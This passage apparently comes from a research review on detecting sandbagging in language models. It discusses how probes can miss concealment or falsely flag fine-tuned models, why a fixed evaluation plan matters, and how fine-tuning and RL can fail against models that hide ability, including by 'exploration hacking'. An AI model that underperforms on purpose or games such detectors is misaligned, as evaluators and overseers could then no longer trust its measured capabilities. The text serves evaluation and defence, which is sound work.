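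These probes classified requests, not answers or intentions, but some of the deception probes tested on sandbagging also average their scores over tokens. If an evaluator trains such a probe on short statements and applies it to a long record of an agent's work, averaging could dilute the score and hide a sandbagger. Using the highest token score instead might lead the evaluator to flag an honest model simply because its record was long. Before relying on the probe, the evaluator should test it on records of similar length, some from a model working normally and some from the same model told to underperform.

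### False accusations without a baseline

Soopal and colleagues show that a probe can mislead when its baseline is a model that has not been fine-tuned. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to fail school mathematics problems when the prompt announced an external audit. In the version they used as a reference, the announcement cut accuracy from 50.5% to 2.0%. A probe trained to distinguish an earlier sandbagging version from the original model also separated the reference version from the original perfectly. But the probe also flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of examples from two models that they had fine-tuned similarly but not to sandbag, so it was detecting fine-tuning. Used as a sandbagging detector, it would have flagged almost any fine-tuned version of the model.

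The researchers next trained a probe to distinguish the sandbagger from an honest twin, fine-tuned on the same prompts but with correct answers. It worked perfectly on that pair, with at most 1.5% false positives. On three new pairs trained with different random seeds, its AUCs were 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489. The first two are far below chance, so the probe tended to rate the honest twin as more suspicious.

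A matched twin is therefore not enough if the probe has learned from only one training run. Comparing a model with itself under two conditions can also mislead, because a probe's score may rise during tests when the model is behaving differently but not sandbagging. One of the honest models harmlessly changed the format of its answers when the audit announcement appeared, and two of the four probes the researchers tried on it flagged the change.

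For a frontier model, an evaluator may have no twin to compare it with. Earlier versions can help, but if they conceal capability in the same way as the final one, comparing them would show no difference. The evaluator may then have to rely on asking the final model harmless questions.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest way to protect a readout is to keep it out of training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback is that a developer who finds a worrying signal can't train it away and has to look for its cause.

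The rule should also cover the choice of which version to release. Suppose a probe misses 10% of concealing models, and a developer makes ten versions that all conceal something. If the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one version will pass. Releasing the version with the best reading would then select for the probe's mistakes, even if no version was trained against the probe. A record of every version tested would at least let an outsider see how many failed.

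Outside evaluators could withhold some questions and probes from the developer, which would prevent it from optimising the model against them, deliberately or by accident. But the evaluators would need access to the model's activations to train and use the probes, and developers have good security reasons to restrict that access. Secrecy also makes it hard for the developer to contest an accusation of concealment. If the evaluator reveals a probe so that the developer can check the result, that probe will no longer be secret when the next model is tested. A third party could examine the evidence instead, but then another organisation would have access to sensitive material.

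Fixing the test in advance also protects against an evaluator who keeps looking until something turns up. Soopal and colleagues decided beforehand that a probe would pass only if it had an AUC of at least 0.9 and at most 10% false positives on four of five held-out training runs. Their probe met the standard on one run, and on two after they added more kinds of honest model to its training data. Without that rule, they might have reported the perfect score on the first pair as the main result. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and chose one using separate validation data, although another starting point often did much better on the final test.

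A fixed plan should also include a check that the behaviour occurs under the exact prompt the detector will use. Soopal and colleagues trained eight other models to fail mathematics when given the audit announcement. All eight did so under the prompt used to check their training, but none of their scores dropped by the required 30 points under the prompt used for the detectors. Scoring a detector on the second prompt would have given little evidence of whether it could catch sandbagging. The drawback of such a strict plan is that the evaluator can't count an unexpected pattern as a result until they have tested it again on new data.

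Fine-tuning is a more independent check, because it can bring out an ability even if the model's activations contain no answer beforehand. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, training on a single correct solution exposed Cedar. But fine-tuning can also miss sandbaggers. Soopal and colleagues fine-tuned their sandbagging model on 50 correct solutions without the audit announcement, and its accuracy with the announcement went from 4% to 1%. The model could already solve many such problems when nothing mentioned an audit, so the training presumably had little to correct. Evaluators should therefore train on prompts that look exactly like the test prompts.

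Reinforcement learning depends more on the model's cooperation, because it strengthens high-reward behaviour only if the model attempts it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models trained to avoid successful actions on biosecurity and AI research tasks, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing useful to reinforce. An evaluator who took the lack of improvement as evidence of inability would be falsely reassured.

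Training on correct solutions avoids that problem, but somebody has to write them, and few people may be able to do that for a dangerous task. The training can also teach the skill it was supposed to reveal. To estimate how much it taught, the evaluator can train a model of similar ability that is believed to be honest on the same solutions, which again requires a baseline. If the check works, the resulting model is better at the dangerous task than the original, and the evaluator has to keep it secure.
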